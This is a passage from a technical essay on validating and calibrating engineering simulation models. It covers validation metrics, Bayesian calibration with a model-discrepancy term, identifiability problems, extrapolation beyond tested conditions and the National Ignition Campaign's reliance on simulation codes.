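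Sensor noise spreads out the measurements, so poor data tend to make a good model look worse under this metric. That is safer than false agreement, although it could lead someone to "correct" a sound model. Vague predictions make a model look better. When the engineer knows some inputs only as intervals, the prediction is a probability box, and the metric counts only the area between the box and the parts of the measured curve that fall outside it. A modeller can therefore reduce the area to zero by making the input ranges wide enough.

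### Testing whether the model could be right

V&V 20 and the area metric measure the size of the disagreement. In *Comparison of the V&V10.1 and V&V20 Modeling Error Quantification Procedures*, Eça, Dowding and colleagues (2022) applied the methods of two ASME standards to the hollow, tapered beam. Both methods aim to estimate the model's error. A hypothesis test instead assesses whether the data are compatible with the model being right.

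The classical version assumes that the model is right and asks how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. For the average of n measurements with a known standard deviation σ, the engineer computes

z = (measured average − predicted average) / (σ/√n)

and rejects the model if z lies outside ±1.96, which would happen to a correct model 5 percent of the time.

Suppose the model predicts an average deflection of 10 millimetres, the true average is 10.5 and σ is 1.16. The test rejects this faulty model only about 14 percent of the time with four beams, but about 99 percent of the time with 100. A team can therefore make its model more likely to pass by testing fewer beams. With enough beams, the test would reject a model that was wrong by a hundredth of a millimetre, an error no user would care about.

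Sornette, Davis and colleagues stress in *Algorithm for Model Validation* that a test can fail to reject a model but can never prove it true. A more useful test includes the error the user can tolerate. According to the National Academies' *Model Validation and Prediction*, the intended use determines this tolerance, and the engineer can compute a confidence interval for the difference between simulation and experiment or test whether that difference exceeds the tolerance.

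The engineer can then accept the model only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. If the tolerance is 1 millimetre and the observed difference is 0.5, testing four beams gives a 95 percent interval from −0.6 to 1.6, which extends beyond the tolerance. Testing a hundred beams gives an interval from 0.3 to 0.7, which lies within it. Under this rule, more data make a good model more likely to be accepted, so the team has a reason to collect them.

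Bayesian tests compare two hypotheses by how probable each one made the data. The ratio is the Bayes factor:

B = p(data | model is right) / p(data | alternative)

Multiplying the earlier odds in favour of the model by B gives the new odds, so a factor near 1 means that the experiment was uninformative. Poor data tend to give such a factor. In the thrust example, suppose the alternative is that the model's error has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 kilonewtons. With the poor sensor, B is 1.08, which is almost no evidence for the model, even though E was well below u_val.

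B depends heavily on the alternative, which is a weakness. With the original sensor, changing the alternative's standard deviation from 5 to 50 raises B from 0.94 to 5.5. If the odds start even, this raises the probability that the model is right from 49 to 85 percent, although the model and the data are the same. The vaguer alternative spreads its probability over so many possible results that it assigns little to the one that occurred. Assigning a probability to a simulation being exactly right is also odd, since every model leaves something out.

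Sornette and colleagues propose multiplying the trust in a model by a factor after each test. The factor depends on how well the model did and on how novel the test was. Ideally, a repeat of the same experiment enlarges the earlier sample rather than counting as another test. This fits the hierarchy, because ten successes with a fixed airfoil are weak evidence that a model works for a rotating blade. But experts have to judge how novel each test is, and Sornette and colleagues acknowledge that these judgments will probably differ.

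### Who decides what is close enough

The required accuracy depends on how the simulation will be used, so no metric can establish that the agreement is good enough. A thrust prediction that is 5 percent too high may be harmless to an engineer who adds a 20 percent margin to the strength of the tower. It could be useless to one choosing between two rotors whose thrust differs by 2 percent, unless the error is about the same for both.

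The tolerance should therefore come from the people who will act on the result. At Sandia National Laboratories, where Oberkampf and Trucano worked, analysts learned that they had to work closely with their "customers", the design, safety and project engineers who made the decisions. The customers know how serious an error would be, and the modellers and experimenters know what accuracy is achievable. Oberkampf and colleagues recommend putting a preliminary accuracy requirement in the ranking table and refining it as the application's needs become clearer.

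Even a careful plan can leave the tolerance unspecified. More than a dozen modellers, experimenters and validation specialists wrote the wind programme's objective, which calls for predictions with an uncertainty "that makes the predictions useful for a specific application" but gives no number. A turbine designer or wind-farm developer still has to set one.

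## Fitting a model to data when the model is wrong

When a simulation misses its tolerance, engineers often calibrate it. The usual method assumes that

measurement = model(x, θ) + noise

where x is the conditions the experimenter sets, such as the load, and θ is the unknown parameters. If some value of θ makes the model exact, more measurements average out the noise and the estimate closes in on that value. But if the model leaves something out, no such value exists, and the fit compensates for the missing physics by shifting θ.

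How much this matters depends on what θ is for. O’Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, distinguishes tuning parameters, which exist only to make a model fit, from physical ones, whose true values matter in themselves. A shifted tuning parameter may do no harm near the data, but a shifted physical parameter is wrong everywhere. An engineer who uses it for another design brings the error into that design too.

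### A machine with friction

O'Hagan's example is a machine that turns effort x into work y. The model is y = βx, where β is the rate at which the machine would convert effort without losses. The true β is 0.65, but friction lowers the real output to

y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At x = 1 the machine delivers 0.62 instead of 0.65, and at x = 4 it delivers 2.17 instead of 2.60. β still has a definite meaning for the real machine, because it is the slope of its output curve at zero effort.

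Fitting the line by least squares gives these estimates, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Measurements | x from 0.1 to 2 | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the middle column, the true value is 3 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and more than 6 with 91, so more data make the engineer more confident in a wrong value. The estimate also depends on the effort levels at which the measurements are taken, because friction takes a larger share of the work at high effort.

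With 91 measurements up to x = 4, the fitted line predicts 3.43 at x = 6, with a standard deviation of 0.07, but the real machine delivers 3.00. Using the true β of 0.65 would give an even worse prediction, 3.90, because the model would still leave out the friction.

O'Hagan's other example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools along with it. Its real temperature peaks at 12.2, but a model fitted to 91 early measurements predicts a peak of 19.4. Fitting the model to measurements that extend past the peak improves the prediction to 11.9 but worsens the estimate of the initial heating rate from 10.6 to 12.8, when the true rate is 10.

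### Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation

In 2001, Kennedy and O’Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed adding the model's error to the equation:

measurement = ρ · model(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

The factor ρ rescales the model's whole output. Later work often sets it to 1, and in the simple machine it would be redundant, because the data could determine only the product ρβ. The function δ(x) is the model discrepancy, which can vary between conditions. The noise is the measurement error, which Kennedy and O'Hagan assumed to be independent and normally distributed.

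Nobody knows the shape of δ beforehand, so they gave it a Gaussian process as its prior distribution. This is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points are jointly normal. A common version has a mean of zero and the covariance

Cov(δ(x), δ(x′)) = σ² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

Here σ is the typical size of the discrepancy, and ℓ sets how far apart two conditions must be before their discrepancies are nearly uncorrelated. If the model's prediction is too low at x = 2, it is probably too low by a similar amount at x = 2.1.

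To test a value of θ, the computer subtracts the model's output from the measurements. If θ is right, the residuals r consist of discrepancy and noise, and their covariance matrix V is the one above with the noise variance added on the diagonal. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior distribution, which describes what the engineer should believe about θ after seeing the data:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(θ) · |V|^(−1/2) · exp(−½ rᵀV⁻¹r)

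Analysts usually sample this distribution with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region of θ in proportion to its probability. If the simulation is slow, they use a second Gaussian process as a surrogate for it.

The engineer also needs values for σ, ℓ and the noise. According to Vaidyanathan (2014), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, Kennedy and O'Hagan estimated the surrogate's settings from the simulation runs, then the remaining ones from the measurements, and held them all fixed while computing the posterior for θ. *Elastic Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Model Calibration* (2026) reports that they recommended fixing some of them both to save computation and because the data determine them poorly. The result therefore omits any uncertainty about those settings, which can be large. *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026) describes a test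 in which the program received the true discrepancy but still could not determine its size and correlation range, because quite different pairs of values explained the same curve about equally well.

### What the extra term repairs

A version of the simple machine with two measurements is small enough to work by hand. Suppose the engineer has exact readings of 1.182 at x = 2 and 2.167 at x = 4. The engineer expects δ to have a standard deviation of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5 between those two points, and has no prior preference about β. The exponent in the posterior is then −½ times

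(r₁² − r₁r₂ + r₂²) / (0.75 × 0.3²), with r₁ = 1.182 − 2β and r₂ = 2.167 − 4β

This is smallest at β = 0.54, and the standard deviation is 0.075. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.39 to 0.69, so it includes the true value, though it's too wide to be of much use. To predict the work at a new x, the engineer adds the inferred discrepancy to βx:

| Effort x | Real work | Prediction | Standard deviation |
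|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.70 | 1.68 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 0.39 |
| 20 | 6.50 | 10.83 | 1.53 |

Between the measurements, the neighbouring residuals determine δ closely and the prediction is good. At x = 6 the prediction is too high, but its uncertainty is wide enough to cover the error. At x = 20 the discrepancy has almost no correlation with anything measured, so its expected value returns to zero and the prediction is just the calibrated line, which is wrong by nearly three standard deviations.

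O'Hagan reports the same pattern from a full study of the machine that he did with Jenný Brynjarsdóttir. With δ in the equation, predictions within the range of the data were good and improved with more measurements. The posterior for β became much broader and no longer got worse with more data, but it still missed 0.65. The prediction at x = 6 was acceptable, but more measurements between 0 and 4 did not improve it, and predictions further out were worse.

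Kennedy and O'Hagan applied their method to prediction within the data. The data were 695 measurements of the radioactive ruthenium deposited around the Tomsk-7 chemical plant in Russia after an accident in 1993. They calibrated a simple plume model with 10 to 25 of these measurements and predicted the deposits at 670 other places. *An improved approach to Bayesian computer model calibration and prediction* (Gu and Wang, 2017) cites Kennedy and O'Hagan's work as evidence that the calibrated model plus δ predicts better than the calibrated model alone.

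### Why the data cannot separate θ from δ

For any value of θ, some function δ makes the sum match reality perfectly. In the simple machine, three quite different values of β fit equally well at x = 2 and x = 4:

| β | δ needed at x = 2 | δ needed at x = 4 | βx at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | +0.18 | +0.17 | 3.00 |
| 0.571 | +0.04 | −0.12 | 3.43 |
| 0.650 | −0.12 | −0.43 | 3.90 |

Measurements at every point between 0 and 4 would not change this, because each β would still have a δ to go with it. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable. Only the prior distribution can favour one row over another, and a prior centred on zero tends to favour the middle row, which needs the smallest discrepancies. This is why the extra term does not bring the estimate to 0.65. (The line that happens to be right at x = 6 has the worst β of the three.)

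The choice of prior therefore affects the answer, as *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) also points out. In the two-measurement example, raising the assumed correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the estimate of β from 0.54 to 0.51.

Gu and Wang measured how little information correlated data can give about a model's parameter. Their model was a constant θ, and they compared the likelihood of its true value, 0, with that of a wrong value, 1. With 200 independent measurements, the log-likelihoods differed by about 100, which is overwhelming evidence for the true value. When the 200 values came from a Gaussian process with a long correlation range, the average difference was 0.93. This favours the true value by a factor of only about 2.5, slightly less than two independent measurements would.

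Adding a different kind of measurement can help more than adding more of the same kind. The 2025 review *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* recommends calibrating to several outputs or operating conditions at once. For the simple machine, an engineer could measure the heat that friction produces, which would give δ almost directly.

### Using what engineers know about the discrepancy

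O'Hagan's remedy is to give δ a better prior. This prior has δ(0) = 0 because friction causes no loss at zero effort, and δ′(0) = 0 because β is the slope at that point. It also requires δ to have a negative slope at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, since the discrepancy should become increasingly negative as effort increases.

A cruder assumption shows how much such knowledge is worth. If the engineer assumes that the loss grows with the square of the effort, so that δ = −ax², the two exact measurements give two equations:

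2β − 4a = 1.182
4β − 16a = 2.167

The solution is β = 0.640 and a = 0.0246. β is now nearly right, and the prediction at x = 6 is 2.95, close to the true 3.00. But the formula also gives 2.95 at x = 20, where the real machine delivers 6.50. The assumption is good enough to estimate β and to extrapolate a short way, but it is badly wrong further out. O'Hagan also concludes that extrapolation requires even better prior knowledge than estimating the parameter does.

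Sometimes the engineer knows only where the model is likely to be good. Nuclear TALENT's *The KOH and BOH frameworks*, from an online course, multiplies the discrepancy's covariance by (x·x′)ʳ, with r above zero, so that the discrepancy is small at low x and can grow as x increases. The course uses this in an exercise that estimates the strength of gravity from a falling ball, with a model that ignores air resistance. Drag hardly matters while the ball is slow, so the model deserves the most trust at early times. Nuclear TALENT's *The ball-drop model* reports that a standard Gaussian process gives good predictions at times with data, but recovering gravity itself takes a better-informed discrepancy.

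When there are few measurements, most of this information has to come from experts' judgement, which mogp-emulator's *Discussion* of expert assessment treats as a method in its own right. Experts can be wrong about δ, but choosing a zero-mean Gaussian process is also a judgement about δ. For the simple machine it is a poor one, because friction never adds work.

### Other ways to settle the parameter

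Several methods make θ identifiable without specific knowledge of the physics, by defining which θ the engineer is looking for. L₂ calibration defines it as the value that minimises the squared difference between model and reality, integrated over the range of conditions:

θ* = argmin ∫ (reality(x) − model(x, θ))² dx

In practice, statisticians first smooth the measurements to estimate reality, then minimise the difference between the model and that estimate. This usually gives a unique answer, and the calibrated model is as accurate as it can be on average over the chosen range. For the simple machine between 0.1 and 4, however, θ* is 0.565, the same value that ordinary least squares approaches. θ* also changes with the range, whereas a physical constant should stay the same.

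Plumlee (2017), in *Bayesian Calibration of Inexact Computer Models*, objected that Kennedy and O'Hagan's method leaves the parameter undefined, which makes its posterior too broad. Plumlee's orthogonal Gaussian process keeps δ but excludes any part of it that a small change in θ could reproduce. For the simple machine, this requires ∫ x·δ(x) dx = 0. The true discrepancy is negative everywhere, so it can't satisfy the condition, and the method again gives 0.565.

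Gu and Wang's scaled Gaussian process is a compromise between the two approaches. It treats the total squared discrepancy, ∫ δ(x)² dx, as a random quantity and makes large values less likely. They argue that calibration has failed if the calibrated model, without its correction term, predicts much worse than the same model with other parameters. That is a sensible requirement for a model that engineers will use in this form. Meeting it does not make the parameters physically true, as the machine's β of 0.65 shows.

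Gardner, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *Learning model discrepancy*, estimate θ first and δ afterwards. For the first stage they use history matching, which discards any parameter value whose output is too far from the measurements. *Calibration and Sensitivity*, a textbook chapter, describes this as a popular and more hands-on alternative to Kennedy and O'Hagan's method. Gardner and colleagues say that separating the stages removes the identifiability problem, but the engineer still has to choose how large a discrepancy to allow. In the simple machine, allowing up to 0.5 keeps every β from 0.42 to 0.67, while allowing only 0.3 would rule out the true value.

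All these methods add δ to the model's output. If the engineer knows which part of the model is wrong, Gardner and colleagues advise correcting that part instead. In turbulence simulations, for example, researchers correct the turbulent stresses by an amount that varies from place to place, then compute the flow with the corrected stresses. For the simple machine, the engineer could change the model to βx / (1 + γx) and estimate both parameters. Two exact measurements would then give β = 0.65 and γ = 0.05, and the model would be right at any effort. This is the only approach here that extrapolates without limit, and it works because the assumed friction law is exactly the true one, whereas the parabola assumed a different law.

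Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, set out to recover the physical parameter θᵖ itself. They split the difference between reality and the model at a trial value θ into three parts:

α(x) + β(x)ᵀ(θ − θᵖ) + remainder

Here α is the discrepancy that would remain at the true parameters, β(x) describes the effect of a small error in θ, and the remainder covers larger errors. The user makes the split unique by fixing the average of α over chosen ranges of x. The default is zero, which assumes that the model's errors cancel out on average. This assumption is false for the simple machine and would lead to an estimate of 0.575.

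| Method | Assumption | β with unlimited data up to x = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint δ = −ax² | Losses grow with the square of effort | 0.642 |
| L₂ calibration | The best average fit is the value wanted | 0.565 |
| Orthogonal Gaussian process | δ contains nothing that θ could imitate | 0.565 |
| Scaled Gaussian process | The total discrepancy is probably small | about 0.565 |
| History matching | δ is nowhere larger than 0.5 | 0.42 to 0.67 |
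| Li and Xiong's default | δ averages zero | 0.575 |
| Friction inside the equation | The friction law has the right form | 0.650 |

### Recent tests

Li and Xiong tried their method on mirrors for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced computer chips. Heat makes the mirrors' thin layers diffuse into each other, which lowers the mirrors' reflectance. The simulation is a single formula with two unknown parameters, one for how well a barrier layer blocks diffusion and one for how sensitive diffusion is to temperature. Li and Xiong calibrated it with measurements at up to 400 degrees and predicted the reflectance between 400 and 500 degrees, where experiments are expensive and can damage the samples.

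| Method | Typical error in reflectance | Measurements inside the 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Xiong | 0.011 | 100% |
| Orthogonal Gaussian process | 0.023 | 60% |
| Li and Xiong without the remainder | 0.028 | 100% |
| Kennedy and O'Hagan | 0.030 | 97.5% |
| Bayesian version of L₂ calibration | 0.113 | 0% |

The L₂ method's result is a serious warning because its narrow posterior for the parameters looked reassuring. The orthogonal process also gave narrow posteriors, and its intervals missed 40 percent of the measurements. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method had nearly three times the error of the best method, but its wide intervals contained almost all the measurements.

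Li and Xiong conclude that recovering the physical parameters is the key to reliable prediction outside the data. The mirror example is weak evidence for this because nobody knows the true parameters, so the test can't show that the method found them. It is also only one data set, which Li and Xiong modified to protect a company's confidential information. In the simple machine, the true β makes the uncorrected prediction at x = 6 worse.

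Their simulated tests do have known parameters, and the method did very well on them. In one, its typical error was 0.011, compared with 0.54 for Kennedy and O'Hagan's method and 0.80 for L₂ calibration. But in every test the true value is the exact midpoint of the range the method searches, and in all but one the simulator's formula also contains a squared term centred on that value. A method biased towards the midpoint for some unrelated reason would also score well, so a fairer test would put the true values off-centre.

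Some applied work still leaves δ out. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (Collins, Huerta and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a model of tin under extreme pressure, using an experiment on Sandia National Laboratories' Z machine, which compresses samples with huge electric currents. The paper fits surrogates to 5499 simulations and estimates 11 material parameters, assuming that the model has no discrepancy. The calibrated velocity curve follows the measured one reasonably well, and the parameters appear better determined than in earlier work, probably because the fit uses the whole curve rather than a single summary number.

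We would expect more data to narrow the distributions whether or not the model is right, as happened with the machine with 91 measurements. Repeating the calibration with a discrepancy term would take little work and would show which of the 11 distributions widen or move. Any distribution that changes depends on the assumption that the model is exact, and nobody should use its values as properties of tin in another simulation.

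## Predicting outside the range that was tested

The calibrated model of the simple machine predicted well between its measurements but poorly far beyond them. Engineers take the same risk whenever the conditions in which they use a model (its application domain) extend beyond those in which they have tested it (its validation domain). This is usual, because nobody would need the simulation if someone had already measured the quantity of interest under the conditions that matter.

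### Three ways to leave the tested range

The most obvious way to predict outside the tested range is to change a parameter, for example by testing at low pressure and predicting at high pressure. NASA engineers did this when they applied Crater, a formula for damage to the space shuttle's tiles, to a piece of foam far larger than any in its tests.

Engineers can also combine parts that they have tested only separately. Wu and colleagues describe the problem in reactor codes, which contain many empirical formulas for effects such as friction between steam and water. The developers of each formula know how well it fits their own experiment, but users who run it in a large program under other conditions do not know how accurate it is. Sornette and colleagues report the same difficulty with electronic circuits. The components respond so nonlinearly, often with thresholds, that engineers cannot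 establish how a circuit behaves by testing one component at a time.

Finally, the prediction may concern a quantity that nobody has measured. Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy term corrects only the measured output, so it does not help here. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues point out in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) that an unmeasured output would need its own discrepancy term, and there would be no data to fit or test it.

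### Why distance is a poor guide

The distance between a prediction and the tested range is not enough to judge how far to trust the prediction, because the physics may change just outside that range. Suppose an engineer has tested a model of water flowing through a pipe between 5 and 60 degrees Celsius. The model will probably still work at 66 degrees. At −1 degree, which is just as far outside the range, the pipe may be full of ice. If the equations leave out freezing, the program will still compute a flow at −1 degree, with no sign in the output that anything is wrong.

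Being outside the tested range is also too common to be informative. If a model has 20 independent inputs and the tests cover the middle 80 percent of each, only about 1 percent of randomly chosen cases lie inside the range on every input. Most of the others are probably harmless. Even a large extrapolation can succeed, as Newton's laws have for masses vastly larger than any in a laboratory. The risk depends on whether a different physical process takes over between the tests and the application, and an engineer needs knowledge of the physics to judge that.

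### Extrapolating the error

In *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, Roy and Oberkampf (2011) extrapolate the model's error as well as its prediction to new parameter values. Their example is a wind tunnel that accelerates air to eight times the speed of sound. The air cools as it expands, and below 80 kelvin it can condense, which spoils the flow and may damage the object being tested. The operators want 95 percent confidence that the air stays at or above 80 kelvin when the supply pressure is 20 megapascals. A single simulation with the expected inputs gives 85.3 kelvin.

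The validation tests, whose data Roy and Oberkampf made up for the illustration, are at lower pressures. For each one they compute the area metric, the area between the predicted and measured distributions:

| Supply pressure | Area metric |
|---|---|
| 7 MPa | 3.10 K |
| 10 MPa | 2.89 K |
| 12 MPa | 2.80 K |
| 20 MPa (extrapolated) | 2.30 ± 0.97 K |

The last row comes from a straight line fitted to the other three, d = 3.518 − 0.0608p, with a 95 percent prediction interval. Roy and Oberkampf take the upper end of the interval, 3.27 kelvin, and widen the predicted probability box by that much on each side. They add another 0.86 kelvin for numerical error. The probability that the temperature falls below 80 kelvin is then between 0 and 25 percent, so the tunnel does not meet the requirement.

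This clearly improves on ignoring the model's error or calibrating it away, which Roy and Oberkampf say was common practice. But the method assumes that the trend continues. Here the line slopes downwards, so the model seems to become more accurate further from the data, with zero error at 58 megapascals. The interval widens with distance, but its width depends on how closely three points happen to follow a line. Their scatter is 0.024 kelvin. If it were 0.1 kelvin, the interval at 20 megapascals would be ±4 kelvin instead of ±0.97.

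The physics may change too. In all three tests, the thin layer of slow air along the tunnel wall flows smoothly, but at 20 megapascals it may be turbulent. Roy and Oberkampf allow for this separately, by simulating the layer in both states and treating the tunnel's effective radius as an unknown value between the two results. They could not have found this problem from the regression. They also state that their method does not cover quantities that nobody has measured, or cases where most of the data come from distantly related systems.

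### Putting the error where it arises

Oliver and colleagues point out that most physical models combine a law that is beyond doubt for the purpose, such as conservation of energy, with less reliable submodels. The submodels often depend on fewer conditions than the system does. In a model of a building, for instance, the formula for how steel stretches depends on the local strain and temperature, but not on the building's shape. An engineer can therefore predict the behaviour of a new building without using the steel formula outside its tested range.

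The method puts the error term inside the doubtful submodel instead of adding it to the output. The error then propagates through the trusted law to every quantity the model computes, including those no one has measured.

Their example is a mass attached to a spring and a damper:

m·ẍ = −kx − cẋ

Here x is the position, the dots mark time derivatives, k is the stiffness of the spring and c is the strength of the damping. Newton's second law is trusted, but the two terms on the right are assumptions. The data are positions at one-second intervals for masses of 1 and 2. The goal is to predict the top speed of a mass of 5 released from x = 4, so both the mass and the quantity being predicted are new. The "real" system is itself a simulation in which, unknown to the modeller, the damping weakens as the fluid in the damper warms up.

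Suppose the modeller first assumes that the equation is exact and fits k and c to the data for mass 1. The fitted stiffness is 2.95, close to the true 3, and the errors in position are small. But several measurements are so far into the tails of the model's predictions that Oliver and colleagues give them a credibility of about one in a million or less. They reject the model for extrapolation because something other than measurement noise is causing the misfit, and the size of its effect at mass 5 is unknown.

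The modeller then lets c vary at random and fits the size of the variation to the data. This makes every measurement plausible under the model, including those for mass 2, which were not used in the fit. But a modeller who doesn't know why the damping varies doesn't know how much it would vary at mass 5, so Oliver and colleagues still refuse to extrapolate.

They change their answer after someone notices that the damper gets warm, which probably changes the viscosity of its fluid. A heavier mass loses energy more slowly, so the fluid should stay closer to its resting temperature and the damping should vary less. If so, the variation fitted at mass 1 is more than enough for mass 5. To check, they refit the model using only the data for mass 2. The standard deviation of c falls from 0.041 to 0.023, as expected. They then make the prediction, and the true speed lies well within the predicted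 distribution.

The equations are the same with and without the observation about heat. Only the modeller's reason for trusting them at mass 5 is different. The equation also shows that this extrapolation is an easy one. With k = 3, the top speeds are:

| Mass | c = 0.7 | c = 0.8 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.23 | 5.04 | 4.87 |
| 5 | 2.71 | 2.66 | 2.61 |

An error of 0.1 in the damping changes the speed by about 3.5 percent at mass 1 but by less than 2 percent at mass 5, so the prediction at mass 5 depends less on the doubtful submodel than the tests did. A prediction at mass 0.5 would depend on it more, and the damping would probably vary more as well.

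Two masses are weak evidence for a trend, and the explanation was correct because Oliver and colleagues built the system that way. They acknowledge that their process cannot detect an unforeseen phenomenon that affects the prediction but not the tests.

### Worst-case bounds

Optimal uncertainty quantification, Owhadi and colleagues' method for computing worst-case bounds, leads to one of three verdicts. The system is safe if even the highest possible probability of failure is acceptable, and unsafe if even the lowest is unacceptable. Otherwise, the engineer does not know enough to decide.

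They apply it to a steel ball, 1.8 millimetres across, fired at a steel plate. Failure means that the ball does not go through. The engineer knows the possible ranges of plate thickness, angle and speed, that the three vary independently, and that the average hole has an area between 5.5 and 7.5 square millimetres. The highest possible probability of failure depends on what else the engineer knows:

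| Knowledge of how the hole depends on the inputs | Bound on the probability of failure |
|---|---|
| The most that each input can change the area, used in a standard inequality | 66.4% |
| The same knowledge, with the tightest possible bound | 43.7% |
| The complete formula | 37.9% |

The last figure comes from the worst case, in which about 38 percent of the plates have the greatest possible thickness and the rest have the least. Every ball hits at the highest speed at which it cannot pierce the thick plates.

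These bounds are guaranteed only if the engineer's assumptions are true. For example, the formula in the last row has seven constants fitted to 56 experiments, and the calculation treats it as exact. Extrapolation requires a further assumption about how much the model can differ from reality where there are no data. In the wind tunnel, an engineer might assume that the area metric changes by at most 0.2 kelvin per megapascal. The metric would then be at most 2.8 + 8 × 0.2 = 4.4 kelvin at 20 megapascals. However, no test above 12 megapascals supports the figure of 0.2, and the bound may not hold if turbulence makes the metric change faster. The advantage of the method is that the assumption is written down, so someone who knows about turbulence can object to it.

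### The National Ignition Campaign

The National Ignition Facility in California fires 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder about 5 millimetres wide. The walls give off X-rays, which blast away the outside of a small capsule and drive the rest inwards. This compresses a frozen layer of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen. If the centre becomes hot and dense enough, alpha particles from the first fusion reactions heat the surrounding fuel, and the reaction spreads. The National Ignition Campaign was meant to achieve ignition, defined as a fusion yield at least equal to the laser energy, by the end of September 2012.

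The designers of the National Ignition Campaign relied mainly on two codes, Lasnex and HYDRA. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *National Ignition Campaign Program Completion Report* (2012) says that more than three decades of experiments had tested the underlying models, but with nearly 100 times less energy. The models had therefore not been tested over the full range of sizes, times, temperatures and densities that ignition required. The campaign went outside the tested range by using higher energies, combining processes under new conditions and aiming for a burn that no laboratory had produced.

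In calculations, an early design had only a small and very uncertain margin at 1 megajoule of laser energy, but by the end of the campaign the laser could deliver 1.8 megajoules. According to slides by Quintenz of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which funded the work, the team tested the design with laser pulses and targets that were predicted to be good enough for ignition.

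The team did not expect the codes to be right in every detail. It planned to use them as a starting point and then adjust the speed, shape and other features of the implosion by experiment. By September 2012 it had these results:

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Temperature of the X-rays | Above the design goal |
| Density of the compressed fuel times its thickness | About 85% of the design value |
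| Pressure at the centre | About 40% of the design value |
| Fusion yield | About 2.5 kilojoules in the best shots |

The best yield was less than 0.2 percent of the laser energy. The campaign completed 84 of its 86 main milestones, and the two it missed were ignition and a preliminary step towards it, limited heating by alpha particles.

The designers had to reduce the peak X-ray drive in the simulations by about 15 percent to match the measured speed of the implosion. After this and other adjustments, the simulations reproduced the path of the capsule wall, its remaining mass, and much of the data on the core's size, shape and temperature. But they still typically overestimated the density at the centre by a factor of two and the yield, the most important quantity, by a factor of several.

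One cause was probably mixing, in which material from the capsule wall gets into the fuel and cools it. Yields dropped sharply when less than about 0.35 to 0.4 milligrams of the wall remained at peak speed. The design called for a remaining mass below this threshold, which the codes had put at a different value. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory listed possible reasons, including unmeasured sources of disturbance, ripples that grew faster than calculated, and fuel layers of uneven thickness. The simplest simulations left all of these out because they treated the capsule as a perfect sphere. Later work identified one of the disturbances as the very thin plastic membrane that held the capsule in place.

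Ignition also magnifies errors. Heating by alpha particles accounts for 10 to 15 percent of a 2-kilojoule yield and about 99 percent of a 1-megajoule yield. Livermore estimated that a fivefold increase in yield would have taken the experiments to the threshold where this heating dominates, and yields fell short of the simplest simulations by roughly the same factor.

Deeney, an NNSA official, acknowledged in Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility's failure to achieve ignition* that the campaign would have achieved ignition if the codes had been accurate. Laser Focus World's *Will NIF number nuclear fusion among its accomplishments?* reported that the NNSA then planned to improve the codes "until agreement with experimental data is achieved". Agreement alone is a poor criterion, because the designers had already obtained it for many quantities by adjusting the drive. By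 2016 the agency was no more confident. The American Institute of Physics quoted an NNSA report that described ignition at the facility in its current configuration as a question of "if" rather than "when".

Before a shot on 5 December 2022, Livermore researchers used machine learning to combine a large set of simulations with data from earlier shots, and put the chance of ignition above 70 percent. The shot used 2.05 megajoules of laser energy and released 3.15 megajoules.

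This was a real forecast and it came true, but one success is little evidence that 70 percent was the right probability. It favours a forecast of 70 percent over one of 50 percent by a factor of only 1.4. The forecast was also a much shorter extrapolation than the one in 2012, since a similar shot in August 2021 had already released about 1.3 megajoules. It is evidence that codes corrected with nearby data can predict the next step, but the campaign had relied on them to do more than that. Peterson, who leads a simulation project at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, still describes the simulations needed to design experiments as "bespoke" in the laboratory's *Cracking Fusion Codes* (2025).

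### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in 1994 that "verification and validation of numerical models of natural systems is impossible," as quoted by Sornette and colleagues. They gave two reasons. First, natural systems are never closed, so something outside the model can always affect the result. In a groundwater model, for example, it could be a crack in the rock that no borehole has hit. Second, different models can fit the same data, as the simple machine did with quite different parameters.

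No test can prove a model true, but Sornette and colleagues argue that validation can be a matter of degree, because confidence grows as a model passes more tests. Users also rarely need a model to be right in every detail. The laws of fluid flow, for example, work well even though they ignore individual molecules.

Engineers validate a model for a stated use. Oliver and colleagues note that Newtonian mechanics is strictly false but still gives valid predictions wherever its errors don't significantly affect the quantity of interest.

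Within the tested range, engineers can estimate a model's error even if the model is not literally true and other models would fit the data equally well. For example, an engineer who has compared a beam model with tests of 100 beams knows roughly how wrong it will be for the next beam from the same factory.

The reply is much weaker under extrapolation, because the degree of accuracy may itself change. Sornette and colleagues concede that the fundamental problem is judging how relevant a test is when its conditions do not overlap with those of the decision. Their formula for updating trust after each test also lowers trust much more for a failure than it raises it for a success. A perfect result in a completely new kind of test can at most triple trust in a model. If we used their suggested scores and graded the campaign's yields as a poor fit in an important new test, trust in the codes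 would fall by a factor of about 2400, and restoring it would take eight perfect results in equally important tests. The scores are arbitrary, but it is sensible for failures to count more than successes.

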